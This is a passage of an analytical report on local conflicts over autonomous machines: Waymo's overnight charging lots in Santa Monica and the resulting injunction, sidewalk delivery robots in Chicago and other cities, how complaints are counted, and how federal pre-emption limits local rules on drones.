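Governments can get a preliminary injunction more easily than private plaintiffs in some cases. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government sues to enforce an ordinance that provides for injunctions and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The court compares the actual harms to each side only if the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

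### The Broadway lots in Santa Monica

Waymo started using the lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway in November 2024. The charging company Voltera Power runs them under permits from October 2023, in which the city explicitly approved 24-hour charging for a driverless fleet, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. The lots are next to apartment buildings, and the cars reached the lots through a narrow alley. The city had asked Waymo to use alleys to reduce street traffic, but later changed its mind. The Samohi, a student newspaper, cites residents who counted more than 300 cars a day passing through the neighborhood.

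Only the state can regulate Waymo's driving, but the city could enforce nuisance law against the use of the land. On November 18, 2025, the city council voted 6–0 to demand that the lots close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept them open. On December 10 the city proposed ten changes instead, including turning off the cars' outside lights during charging and keeping them from circling within half a mile of the lots overnight. Romy Ganschow, the city's lead lawyer on the case, told The Samohi that Waymo called circling farther away "too burdensome".

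Waymo sued the city on December 17, and the city sued Waymo a week later. Ferris (2026), in *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo’s Santa Monica charging station*, calls it the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging. Waymo relied on its permits and on a state law that limits cities' power to obstruct car chargers unless the chargers have a "specific, adverse health or safety impact". If courts apply this law to the lots, the city would have to prove something much closer to danger, and lost sleep might not be enough unless a court treats it as a health impact.

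On July 27, 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips of the Los Angeles County Superior Court barred Waymo from operating the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. until trial. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the court found a reasonable probability that the city would win, because the continual noise, lights and traffic interfered with residents' comfortable enjoyment of their homes. It also found that residents would suffer more without the injunction than Waymo would under it, since Waymo could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day.

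That comparison may have understated the cost to Waymo. The order closed the lots for 29% of the day, when the fewest people want rides, so charging moves to hours when the cars could be earning money. If Waymo made up the lost time at public chargers, other drivers could have to wait longer. *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access* (Hsu, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have already filled public fast-charging stations in San Diego and made other drivers queue. But lost charging hours are much easier to put a price on than residents' lost sleep.

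### Sworn accounts and sound measurements

The city's evidence was largely residents' accounts of what they heard. Victoria Benchuk swore that beeping, motors and workers' voices woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week, which had not happened before the lot opened. Paula Achter, who works from home, moved to a different part of her apartment to work. ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026) also quotes Achter's belief that the local birds had left because of "the Waymo frequency", which is much harder to believe than the rest. The city's demand letter described neighbors waking to as many as 85 beeps in a row.

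Waymo responded that city code enforcement staff had measured the sound at the facility in 2025 and found no violation of the city's exterior noise standards. Waymo's lawsuit added that the city never formally cited the company and had acknowledged in September 2025 that noise complaints "have subsided".

Both accounts could be true, because noise standards often average sound over several minutes. In a hypothetical case, the limit is 50 dB averaged over 15 minutes, and each beep reaches a window at 65 dB for half a second. Twelve beeps in that period would average 43 dB, which is legal, but at 3 a.m. they could easily wake a child. Without the decibel readings and the times and places where staff took them, the lack of a violation is weak evidence of what Benchuk's son heard. The nuisance test also depends on whether the noise would seriously disturb a normal person, so a measurement below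 the limit is evidence for Waymo but not a complete defense.

Waymo's mitigation dealt with most of the complaints one by one:

| Complaint | What Waymo did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing beeps | Changed the software, which it said cut the noise by more than 90% | Complaints continued after the summer 2025 change |
| Cars in the alley | Kept cars below 10 mph; updated software on December 15 to cut long waits by more than half | Neighbors reported humming and clunking over manhole covers before the update |
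| Lights | Added barriers and plants; turned off some lights during charging from December 15 | Neighbors described a "mini-Las Vegas" before the update |
| Vacuuming | Bought quieter vacuums and stopped using them from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Not among the main complaints in the city's case |
| Workers talking | Told staff to avoid loud conversation | Neighbors still reported loud talking at night |

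If the 90% reduction refers to sound energy, it is a cut of about 10 dB, and the beeps would still sound about half as loud as before. Bamboo and cypress around a lot block light better than sound, and ten-foot plants do little to shield upstairs windows.

According to Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* (2026), Phillips accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but found that the efforts were not "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance". The legal question was whether the remaining disturbance still interfered substantially with people's lives, so even a large improvement might not be enough. The weakness in the city's case is that Benchuk's and Achter's accounts mostly describe conditions before Waymo's biggest software update, since they appeared in court papers filed on December 24, only nine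 days after it. Evidence from the spring and summer of 2026 would better show whether the update worked.

Waymo also blamed the neighbors for some of the congestion. Some residents had blocked the cars with their bodies or with orange cones, much as protesters did in San Francisco, and called it "stacking". One of them, known as Stacker One, told The Samohi that the goal was "to do anything that could somehow cause Waymo to stop operating". Complaints about queues therefore deserve some suspicion, but Waymo attributed only about 15% of the reported congestion to deliberate obstruction. Blocking the alley also doesn't explain the workers' voices or lights inside the lots.

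The lawsuit was hard on the witnesses. Waymo's lawyers subpoenaed the 12 residents who had given statements for the city, asking for messages about complaints and about "stacking". Nancy Taylor, one of the 12, spent about 16 hours responding. Suing would be much harder for neighbors without a city attorney willing to bring the case, so lawsuits probably reveal only a small part of the annoyance that charging lots cause.

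### The stay

Waymo appealed and asked Phillips to suspend the order, but he refused on August 7. According to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026), he wrote that the request relied mainly on a marketing employee's apparent hearsay and did not change the city's likelihood of success, the "grave or irreparable harm to Waymo" or the balance of hardships. That wording closely matches the *IT Corp.* steps, which suggests that the presumption in favor of governments helped the city.

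Waymo then asked the Court of Appeal for a *writ of supersedeas*, an order that pauses a lower court's ruling during an appeal. The court granted a temporary stay on August 14, before the city had filed its opposition (City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026)), and Waymo went back to working through the night after an 18-day ban. Comparing residents' sleep during the ban with their sleep after the lots reopened at night could have shown how much of the disturbance came from the lots.

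In September the court extended the pause for the length of the appeal. Hall (2026), in *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case*, describes the injunction as overturned, but in the order he quotes, it is only "stayed during the pendency of the appeal". Neither the appeal nor the nuisance claim has been decided. Phillips had scheduled a conference for October 23 to review possible fixes at the lots, but no public account of its result seems to have appeared. Waymo had less reason to agree to fixes while the injunction was suspended.

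The injunction is hard to classify as a loss of license. Court orders count, but this one only imposed a curfew at two lots, which would not otherwise count, and Waymo kept its permits and service throughout. The cause is clearer, since the judge's reported reasons were noise, lights and traffic. The city had also raised safety, pointing to a night when dozens of cars filled the alley for about 20 minutes and could have blocked an ambulance. Fox LA had covered a Waymo hitting a child in Santa Monica. Neither incident is among the judge's reported reasons. But as in College Station, the kind of proceeding favored complaints about noise, so the ruling doesn't show that residents cared little about crashes.

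## Sidewalk robots and the people who must walk around them

Far more people use sidewalks than live beside robotaxi charging lots. Delivery robots travel on sidewalks at about walking pace, and people usually complain that the robots get in the way.

### When a robot meets a pedestrian

A sidewalk robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people and objects ahead. It slows as it gets close to someone, and if its software finds no clear way past, it stops and waits. How much a human helps depends on the company. The Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reports that a person always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves and staff step in when necessary.

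A sidewalk robot can prevent most collisions by stopping, but pedestrians must then go around it, and someone in a wheelchair can get past only if the gap is wide enough.

On a sidewalk with four feet of clear path between a wall and a row of planters, a robot two feet wide that pulls tight against one side leaves two feet. US accessibility rules generally require three feet for a wheelchair and allow 32 inches only at a very short pinch point, so the gap is eight inches too narrow even under the exception. On the same sidewalk, a Starship robot would leave 26 inches and FedEx's larger Roxo would leave 20, based on the widths of 57 cm and 71 cm given in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024).

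A two-foot-wide robot that keeps to one edge needs a five-foot-wide path to leave three feet clear. If it stops in the middle, the path has to be eight feet wide, because all three feet must be on the same side. On anything narrower, the robot and the wheelchair user wait for each other to move. Unless the robot can reverse or a remote operator steps in, the wheelchair user has to back up.

Even on a wide sidewalk, a robot can block a curb ramp, the short slope that lets a wheelchair get between the street and the sidewalk. In October 2019, a Starship robot blocked a ramp at the University of Pittsburgh and kept a student in a wheelchair from getting out of the road. She described it on Twitter, and the university paused its test of the robots, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). Han and colleagues say the pause was brief, and that people accused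 the student of "whining" because she "was not hit by a car".

### What researchers saw on the sidewalk

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week walking beside delivery robots in each of two districts of Seoul. One was a crowded part of the center with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, and the other was a new district of offices and apartments on the outskirts. In both, people consistently gave way and the robots rarely moved aside first. The robots played the sound of a car horn or a polite recorded voice to clear a path.

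In the center, most people walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone, so they tended to notice a robot only at the last moment. Cheon and Shin describe the robots there as roughly knee-high. At 72 cm, they would reach the middle of most adults' thighs, still well below eye level.

Cheon and Shin chose sites where robots had been running for more than a year, partly so that the novelty would have worn off, and people were still making way for the robots. The study does not settle whether people minded. Cheon and Shin give no counts and call their findings partial, since the paper is mainly about the method of walking along. The word "consistently" therefore rests on two weeks of observation.

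Han and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which researchers watched a public pilot in Pittsburgh and interviewed people on the street. Stuck robots blocked part of the sidewalk, dogs barked and lunged at the robots, and some passersby helped the robots while others ignored them. Han and colleagues also cite Gehrke and colleagues (2023), who found that robots on a college campus were convenient but got in pedestrians' way and created potentially unsafe conditions, especially for cyclists.

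Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would make them compete for space on the sidewalk. Eight roboticists from companies and universities said that accessibility problems often arise because companies address accessibility only after something has gone wrong. The researchers then paired people from the two groups in four design workshops. The interviews and workshops took place over video calls, and the disabled participants watched a video of a robot to make sure they were familiar with the idea. They were 32.5 years old on average, much younger than most people who use wheelchairs or walkers. The interviews are good evidence of what disabled people expect from robots and why, but they can't show how often a robot blocks someone.

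In Philadelphia, where Uber Eats uses robots made by Avride, a company spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company has no publicly available data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates. One resident needed about ten phone calls and half a day to complain about a robot, which is more effort than most people who step around one will make.

### Existence acceptance

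Researchers usually measure acceptance of a technology by asking whether people intend to use it, and predict the answer from how useful and easy to use it seems. These questions make little sense for a pedestrian who never orders anything by robot. Abrams and colleagues therefore proposed the concept of *existence acceptance*, the willingness of non-users to have the machines around.

People can have one kind of acceptance without the other. A person might order lunch by robot every week and still not want ten of them waiting outside the building. Someone else might never order from one but enjoy seeing them go by. A survey that asks only "would you use this?" would miss how both people feel about the robots being there. Existence acceptance is an individual's view, so it also differs from social license, which a community grants or withholds.

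Bystanders often have to help the robots as well as accept them. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024) used 177 TikTok videos of people meeting delivery robots to identify three typical problems: people stood in the robot's way, the robot could not press the button at a crossing, or it got stuck and needed a push. In each case the company relied on unpaid help from a stranger.

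Yu and colleagues then tested ways of getting that help with 24 people in virtual reality. Spoken requests, like those of the Seoul robots, seemed less polite and made people more uncomfortable. People were more willing to help when the robot turned the task into a game, for example by projecting onto the ground a falling-block puzzle that they solved by moving out of the way. The participants weren't trying to get to work, though, and a commuter might well find the puzzle more annoying than a spoken request.

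### The Chicago pilot

Chicago is a good place to see whether obstruction has political consequences, because the city allowed the robots as an experiment with an end date. Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced the program in July 2022, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). Companies deliver for local restaurants within a small radius. Coco got its license in November 2024, and Serve launched in September 2025.

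CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that companies must also report injuries and that the pilot cannot continue past May 2027 unless the city council acts. The city's transportation department said it was assessing whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The pilot is therefore officially supposed to test for nuisance, among other things.

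Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, liked the robots until he met one with its headlights on while walking with his family, and they all instinctively moved out of its way. He started a petition to pause the program until the city published its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. The Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots* (2026) quotes Ainsley Harris of Lincoln Park, who found the first robot "kind of cute" but changed her mind when their operations ramped up. Both liked the machines less with exposure, like the Dublin resident who began to mind Manna's drones only when the flights became more frequent, whereas the unfamiliarity explanation predicts that people will like them more.

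The petition had just over 800 signatures in late November 2025. *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025) reported 2,500 two weeks later. The petition's page, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, showed more than 3,600 by February 17, 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than 4,300 in early May. A BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline put the total at around 4,400 in June.

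| Period | Signatures added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 26 to December 10, 2025 | About 1,700 | 120 |
| December 10 to February 17 | About 1,100 | 16 |
| February 17 to May 4 | About 700 | 9 |
| May 4 to mid-June | About 100 | 2 |

The third period included the most alarming events of the pilot. On March 22, a Serve robot drove into a bus shelter in West Town and shattered a glass panel. Two days later, a Coco robot broke another shelter. Nobody was hurt, but videos of both crashes went viral. The petition still grew more slowly than before, though it should have sped up if danger was what moved people to sign. Petitions normally slow down as they run out of sympathizers, so the crashes may have kept this one from slowing further. But any effect was small compared with the growth in the first two weeks, when the campaign was new and on television.

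### What people complained about

According to CBS News, the most common theme in the responses Robertson collected was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. People who used wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected. The responses came from people who had found the petition, so they show what bothered the critics most but not how most Chicagoans feel.

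Some people had been hurt. Anthony Jonas told CBS News about walking around a corner, stumbling over a robot and hitting an eyelid on its visibility flag, which required stitches. A Lincoln Park resident told the Chicago Tribune about tripping over a Serve robot on the way to a bus and needing stitches and a tetanus shot. The two accounts are similar and may describe the same accident. Serve said the person in the Tribune's account walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim. Caity Collins, who works at a restaurant in Lincoln Park, told Jordan that a robot had rammed the back of her leg.

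Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a republished Tribune story. Some of those incidents involved harm to the robots. Somebody flipped three Serve robots in December, and a Coco robot ended up in a canal.

Robertson's campaign resembles San Francisco's case against robotaxis. People mostly reported obstruction, but the demands were about safety and disability access. The petition also mentions interference with emergency vehicles. This difference between complaints and demands need not be a tactic, since a blocked sidewalk can be both a nuisance and a danger. But a researcher would code the petition as "danger" based on its demands and as "nuisance" based on the complaints.

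### Wards that refused expansion

In early 2026 Daniel La Spata, who represents Chicago's 1st Ward on the city council, asked residents whether delivery robots should expand there. Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots* reports almost 500 replies, about 1% of the ward's population. According to the 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. La Spata announced that neither company would expand in the ward, but did not ask Coco to leave the small area where it already operated.

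People who answer such a survey probably have stronger opinions than their neighbors. But the survey asked whether they wanted more robots around them, not whether they would order from one, so it is still a rough measure of existence acceptance.

The refusal counts as a small loss of license, and its timing favors the nuisance explanation. La Spata announced it on February 10, six weeks before the bus shelters broke. But injuries had already been in the news, and the newsletter mentions both safety and accessibility without ranking them. After the two crashes in March, La Spata said it was "hard for this technology to operate safely" in Chicago. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose", and the city kept it going. Coco blamed its crash on its human operators rather than its sensors, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists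 say*.

Other accounts make the restrictions sound much larger. Popular Science says La Spata temporarily banned both companies from operating in the ward. Living Streets' *Delivery Robots* describes a ban in "a large part of Chicago", while the BBC story mentions two small areas. Living Streets also calls the pause at the University of Pittsburgh a ban. Someone counting lost permissions from these summaries would record several expulsions, but the actual events were a refusal to allow expansion and a brief pause.

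The complaints have continued. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents' frustration after a cluster of robots gathered there at the end of August. Coco told ABC7 Chicago (2026) that it had cleared the robots within minutes and fixed the routing problem. In October, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026), two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, rather than of obstruction or injury.

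Even so, Serve expanded in early December into Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, which together have more than 48,000 residents (CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*). The citywide decision is still to come. The pilot will end after May 2027 unless the council acts, so the robots' supporters need a vote to keep them. Opponents of Amazon's drones in Richardson have no such deadline to work with.

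### One three-thousandth of a car

Serve's main answer to safety concerns is that its robots are tiny compared with cars. Vignesh Ram of Serve told Jordan that they carry 1/3,000 of a car's kinetic energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the ratio between a car and a robot is:

(car mass ÷ robot mass) × (car speed ÷ robot speed)²

An 1,800 kg car at 30 mph has 18 times the mass and 6 times the speed of a 100 kg robot at 5 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the robot has about 1/650 of the car's energy, nearly five times Serve's fraction. Serve's number would be right for a robot of about 22 kg at the same speeds. For a 100 kg robot, it would be right only if the car were going 65 mph, an unrealistic speed for a one-mile food delivery.

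Sidewalk robots can differ greatly in weight and speed. The Avride robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds, according to NJDOT BPRC (2026), a New Jersey resource center on cycling and walking. The standards in the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* allow robots to weigh up to 150 pounds with cargo and travel at about 5 mph. Pennsylvania's rules, as Han and colleagues describe them, allow up to 500 pounds without cargo and 12 mph.

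| Robot | Kinetic energy | Share of the car's 162,000 joules |
|---|---|---|
| Avride in Jersey City, 55 lb at 5 mph | 62 joules | 1/2,600 |
| Boston's limit, 150 lb at 5 mph | 170 joules | 1/950 |
| Example above, 100 kg at 5 mph | 250 joules | 1/650 |
| Pennsylvania's limit, 500 lb at 12 mph | 3,260 joules | 1/50 |

Every row except perhaps the last is consistent with Serve's basic point. A robot at 5 mph is very unlikely to kill anyone it hits, while a car at 30 mph easily could. If each robot trip replaces a car trip, as Serve argues, streets should become safer.

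But a person's own motion also adds energy to a collision. In October 2025 a cyclist in Jersey City collided with an Avride robot in a bike lane and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. A rider and bicycle weighing 90 kg and moving at 15 mph carry about 2,000 joules, more than 30 times the robot's energy. Jonas was also hurt by stumbling over a robot. In accidents like these, the robot is dangerous mainly as an obstacle, so its low speed offers little protection.

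Energy doesn't determine how often accidents happen, either. One injury in 30,000 miles would be a far higher rate than that of American motor vehicles, which injure roughly one person per 1.3 million miles. A single case is too little to estimate a rate from, and car injuries are usually worse, but the comparison shows why "1/3,000 of the energy" can't mean "1/3,000 of the risk".

How much a stopped robot obstructs a pedestrian depends on its width, where it stopped and how long it stays there. The figures above don't measure this. A stopped robot has no kinetic energy, but it takes up as much of the path as a moving one.

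### Restrictions from 2017 to 2026

In May 2017 Norman Yee, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed banning delivery robots because they might obstruct older people, children and people with disabilities. Darrow (2017), in *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb*, reported that the robots were still on trial runs with people close by, and that it was unclear whether any had hit anyone. Yee nevertheless called the robots a safety issue overall. That December the board adopted strict limits instead of a ban, including caps of three robots per company and nine citywide.

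Toronto went further in 2021 and banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. According to Living Streets, the reason was accessibility for disabled people. Both cities acted mainly because they expected robots to block people who could not easily go around them. As with delayed ambulances, whether this counts as nuisance or danger depends on how those terms are defined.

Responses to sidewalk robots in 2026 were mixed. In Philadelphia, state representative Ben Waxman asked the city council in May to keep robots off narrow sidewalks and busy commercial corridors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He argued that they were a safety hazard, the argument most likely to work because a 2020 state law limits what cities can do but makes an exception for hazards. In Britain, Living Streets (2026) asked the transport secretary in June for national rules, since robots were operating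 in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol and other cities without any law that explicitly allowed them. Culver City, next to Los Angeles, approved a one-year pilot in August (*City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*, Culver City Crossroads, 2026).

### Remedies for a blocked sidewalk

Speed caps are a common rule meant to reduce danger, but they can make the nuisance worse by keeping robots on the sidewalk for longer. Cutting a robot's speed from 5 mph to 3 mph removes 64% of its kinetic energy. But suppose robots in one neighborhood make 100 deliveries an hour, each a mile out and a mile back. At 5 mph a round trip takes 24 minutes, so about 40 robots are on the sidewalks at any moment. At 3 mph it takes 40 minutes, and the number rises to about 67.

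Fleet caps limit obstruction directly. Boston's standards would start a trial with no more than 12 robots and raise the number gradually if the trial goes safely. On the same assumptions, 12 robots at 5 mph could make at most 30 deliveries an hour, so companies will push for a higher cap, much as drone operators push for more flights. A cap also does little about clusters like the one in the Chicago video, where the robots were a problem because they were all in one place.

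A minimum sidewalk width fits the complaint best, though Boston's published summary doesn't include one. By the arithmetic above, a city could limit two-foot robots to sidewalks with at least five feet of clear path and require them to stop at the edge. If robots can stop anywhere, the minimum has to be eight feet. Such a rule would probably exclude robots from many of the older, narrower streets where restaurants and customers are. It would also require up-to-date maps, since café tables and snow narrow a sidewalk from one day to the next. Robots could help make those maps. Hoboken, New Jersey, planned to use some in July and August 2026 to record the condition of its sidewalks and curb ramps. But according to NJDOT BPRC, delivery companies elsewhere do not appear to share such data, though they advertise it as a benefit when proposing pilots.

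Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) explores whether fees on robots could pay for wider sidewalks. Fees could also pay for new curb ramps, which would help wheelchair users whether or not a robot is nearby. But a flat fee per robot gives a company no reason to avoid blocking people, because the company pays the same wherever its robots stop. A charge for each minute a robot stands in a narrow path would do more to keep paths clear, and the companies already know where their robots stop. The city would have to get that data and avoid approving more robots just because it had come to rely on the money.

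## How complaints turn into local restrictions

A city can set a minimum sidewalk width for robots or charge them by the minute only if its state allows it, and whether it tries usually depends on who has complained. Before officials can turn a complaint into a rule, they have to count it, categorize it and match it to a power they hold, and each step can change what the complaint seems to be about.

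### Who complains

Airports have counted noise complaints for much longer than drone companies have. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) reports that Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 complaints in 2015, and that two people in one house made 6,852 of them, or almost 19 a day. Only 42 households complained to Denver's airport, and one person living 30 miles away made 73% of the complaints.

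Totals like these can't reliably rank airports. Dulles, Washington's other big airport, logged 1,223 complaints, nearly twice as many as the 688 in Portland, Oregon. But without its busiest caller Dulles had 199, while Portland still had 268 without its busiest five. Some totals also partly reflect deliberate campaigns. AviationPros' *Aircraft Noise Complaints* describes people who campaigned to reach the top of their airport's monthly list.

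Dourado and Russell worry that "a tiny but vocal group" is driving aviation policy. Their evidence, which they admit is circumstantial, is that American aircraft noise standards have only become stricter. Standards could also have tightened because engines got quieter, or because many people who never called to complain were annoyed. MPR News' *Researchers* (2016) notes that the paper's publisher, the Mercatus Center, generally opposes regulation.

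Some of the paper's own figures count against its argument. The 890,376 complaints that San Francisco's airport received in 2015 came from 9,561 callers, more than twice the number of people who signed the petition against Chicago's delivery robots.

The paper measures calls, but most annoyed people never call. Some get used to the noise, insulate their homes or move away, and those who do complain tend to be older and better educated than their neighbors. Noise researchers therefore ask a sample of residents how annoyed they are instead of relying on complaints. A complaint total can be thousands of times the number of unhappy people, as it was for the house in Washington, or it can miss nearly all of them.

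### Why a few neighbors organize better than many customers

Dourado and Russell suggest in a note that airport noise fits Mancur Olson's theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people don't join a campaign just because their group would gain from it. A purely self-interested person joins if *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is how much taking part raises the chance of success, *v* is what success is worth to that person, and *c* is the cost of taking part.

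Suppose a drone site is worth $20 a year to each of 20,000 customers and costs each of 200 neighbors $1,000 a year in lost peace. Attending a council meeting takes an evening that each person values at $50, and raises the chance of the decision they want by ten percentage points. Attending is therefore worth $100 to a neighbor and $2 to a customer, so only neighbors go. The council hears no support for the site, although its yearly benefits ($400,000) are twice its costs ($200,000).

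Neighbors can also be tempted to let others do the work, but it is easier to notice who skipped a meeting among people on a few streets than among 20,000 customers.

The theory also predicts that the company will organize best, because it has more at stake than any neighbor and can pay people to attend, so Amazon's customers don't need to attend if Amazon does. The theory doesn't explain the Denver caller very well. Someone 30 miles from an airport probably hears much less noise than someone beside it, so unusual sensitivity is a better explanation than an unusually large burden.

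### Who counts

Austin, Texas, publishes a running count of problems with robotaxis. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, staff compile it from reports from other departments and requests to 311, the city's non-emergency line. Nobody validates the reports, and the count leaves out complaints posted only on social media.

Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) found that fire and police officials made 31 of the first 73 complaints. The count therefore depends heavily on how diligently those two departments file reports. By 2026 the total had reached 248, according to The Austin Chronicle.

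That total mixes collisions and near misses with stalled cars and cars that ignored police officers' directions. Nearly 30% of the first 73 incidents were near misses, which involve danger, so the total can't be used to measure either nuisance or danger. The Texas Tribune reports that the city recorded only two crashes involving a self-driving car in 2024, when the surrounding county had 15,872 crashes. That comparison makes the cars look safer than it should, because few were operating after Cruise suspended its driverless service in October 2023.

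KVUE reports that Austin passes the reports to the car companies and the Texas Department of Transportation, and that Jen Weaver, a member of the city's Downtown Commission, objected to city workers doing this job for the companies. In California, the City of San Francisco, which has no power over the cars, tells residents how to report a robotaxi to 311 and also lists three agencies that do have power over them: the state utilities commission, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal car safety regulator.

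Complaints about Amazon's drones often go to Amazon, which decides how to present them. The company told reporters that fewer than 1% of its inquiries in 2026 had involved noise, according to TechSpot. If inquiries include customers' questions about orders, that percentage would be tiny even if the neighbors were miserable. One Richardson resident counted 52 drones over her home in a day, an average of one every 15 minutes during the hours Amazon may fly there, 7 a.m. to 8 p.m.

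### Who may act

A city that wants to act on a complaint has to find a power that a higher level of government hasn't taken. When a higher level bars a lower one from regulating something, lawyers call it *pre-emption*. Cities' powers differ sharply between the three machines:

| Machine | Who controls its operation | What a city can use |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones | Federal Aviation Administration | Zoning of launch sites, privacy and trespass laws, nuisance suits |
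| Robotaxis in California | State utilities commission and Department of Motor Vehicles | Zoning of charging lots, nuisance suits, non-binding resolutions |
| Sidewalk robots in Pennsylvania | State law | Restrictions on hazards |
| Sidewalk robots in Chicago | City council | Any limit, including a ban |

Cities can also refuse to buy a technology, which requires no special legal ground. Portland's council has considered a one-year pause on new city contracts for AI tools, according to The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026). But refusing to buy does not restrict companies like Amazon and Waymo when they sell to residents rather than the city.

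Limits on local restrictions are strictest for drones. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023) gives the agency's view that only the federal government may regulate aviation safety and the efficient use of the airspace, at any altitude. A city can't even copy a federal safety rule and enforce it locally. It can still decide where drones take off and land, because that is a matter of land use. It can also restrict flights just above a property if they substantially interfere with the owner's use and enjoyment of it, which is very close to the legal test for a nuisance.

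The purpose of a local law therefore matters as much as its content. The FAA thinks a council's ban on low drone flights over a school would probably stand if its aim is to protect the children's privacy. If the aim is to protect them from a falling drone, the council is regulating aviation safety and federal law pre-empts the ban, so a competent city attorney would advise the council to cite privacy as the purpose.

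A local rule with a permitted purpose can still be struck down if it goes too far. Newton, Massachusetts, barred drones from flying below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission, and required the city's permission over public property. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so the two requirements left almost nowhere to fly without permission. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal judge struck them down as an "essential ban". The FAA thinks a citywide ban based on privacy would very likely fail too.

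The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 may also protect commercial drones from some local rules. It bars states from passing laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of air carriers with federal permission to carry goods between states. A curfew that a city could impose on hobbyists might therefore be illegal when applied to a delivery company. The legality of local noise codes is also uncertain, because the FAA claims authority over aircraft noise at its source. A city's legally safest option is probably to regulate the launch site.

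In Massachusetts, the state's attorney general must also decide whether each new town bylaw is consistent with state law and the constitution, as Town of Sudbury's *2025 Bylaw Changes* (2025) explains. This review gave Westborough's voters a reason to avoid the subject of crashes in their bylaw, even without a legal challenge from Amazon.

### The rule for drones flown out of sight

Federal rules normally require a drone's operator to keep it in sight, which makes a delivery business unworkable, so the FAA lets companies such as Amazon fly farther through individual waivers and approvals. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, to replace this case-by-case system. According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, could fly up to 400 feet above the ground in areas the FAA had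 approved. They could fly over people, with limits that depend on population density. Companies would need a permit or, for larger and riskier operations, a certificate. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, lists package delivery among the lower-risk work that needs only a permit.

Operators would have to report unplanned landings, security breaches, failures of the data services that keep drones apart, and any event causing more than $500 of property damage. A crash into a garage would probably produce a federal record, but 50 flights a day over the same garage would not, however many people they annoyed.

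The FAA's final Part 108 rule is late. Ryan reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that Congress gave the agency until December 7, 2026, to issue it, and that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July 10. Companies were still flying under waivers when Kaye wrote on the day of the deadline. One difficulty is that the proposed rule would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone. The FAA reopened public comments on that question in January.

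Laura Kilgarriff, an aviation lawyer, told Kaye that the final rule will greatly increase flights and may lead more cities to test what they can control through land use. In August CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, sought clearer limits on cities by asking the FAA to write federal pre-emption explicitly into a separate proposed rule on drones near critical infrastructure. But DroneXL (2026) reported suggested wording for that rule that would leave states in charge of trespass, privacy, land use and nuisance. If the FAA adopted similar wording, nuisance would remain one of the few grounds on which local governments could act.

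### Why official reasons are poor evidence

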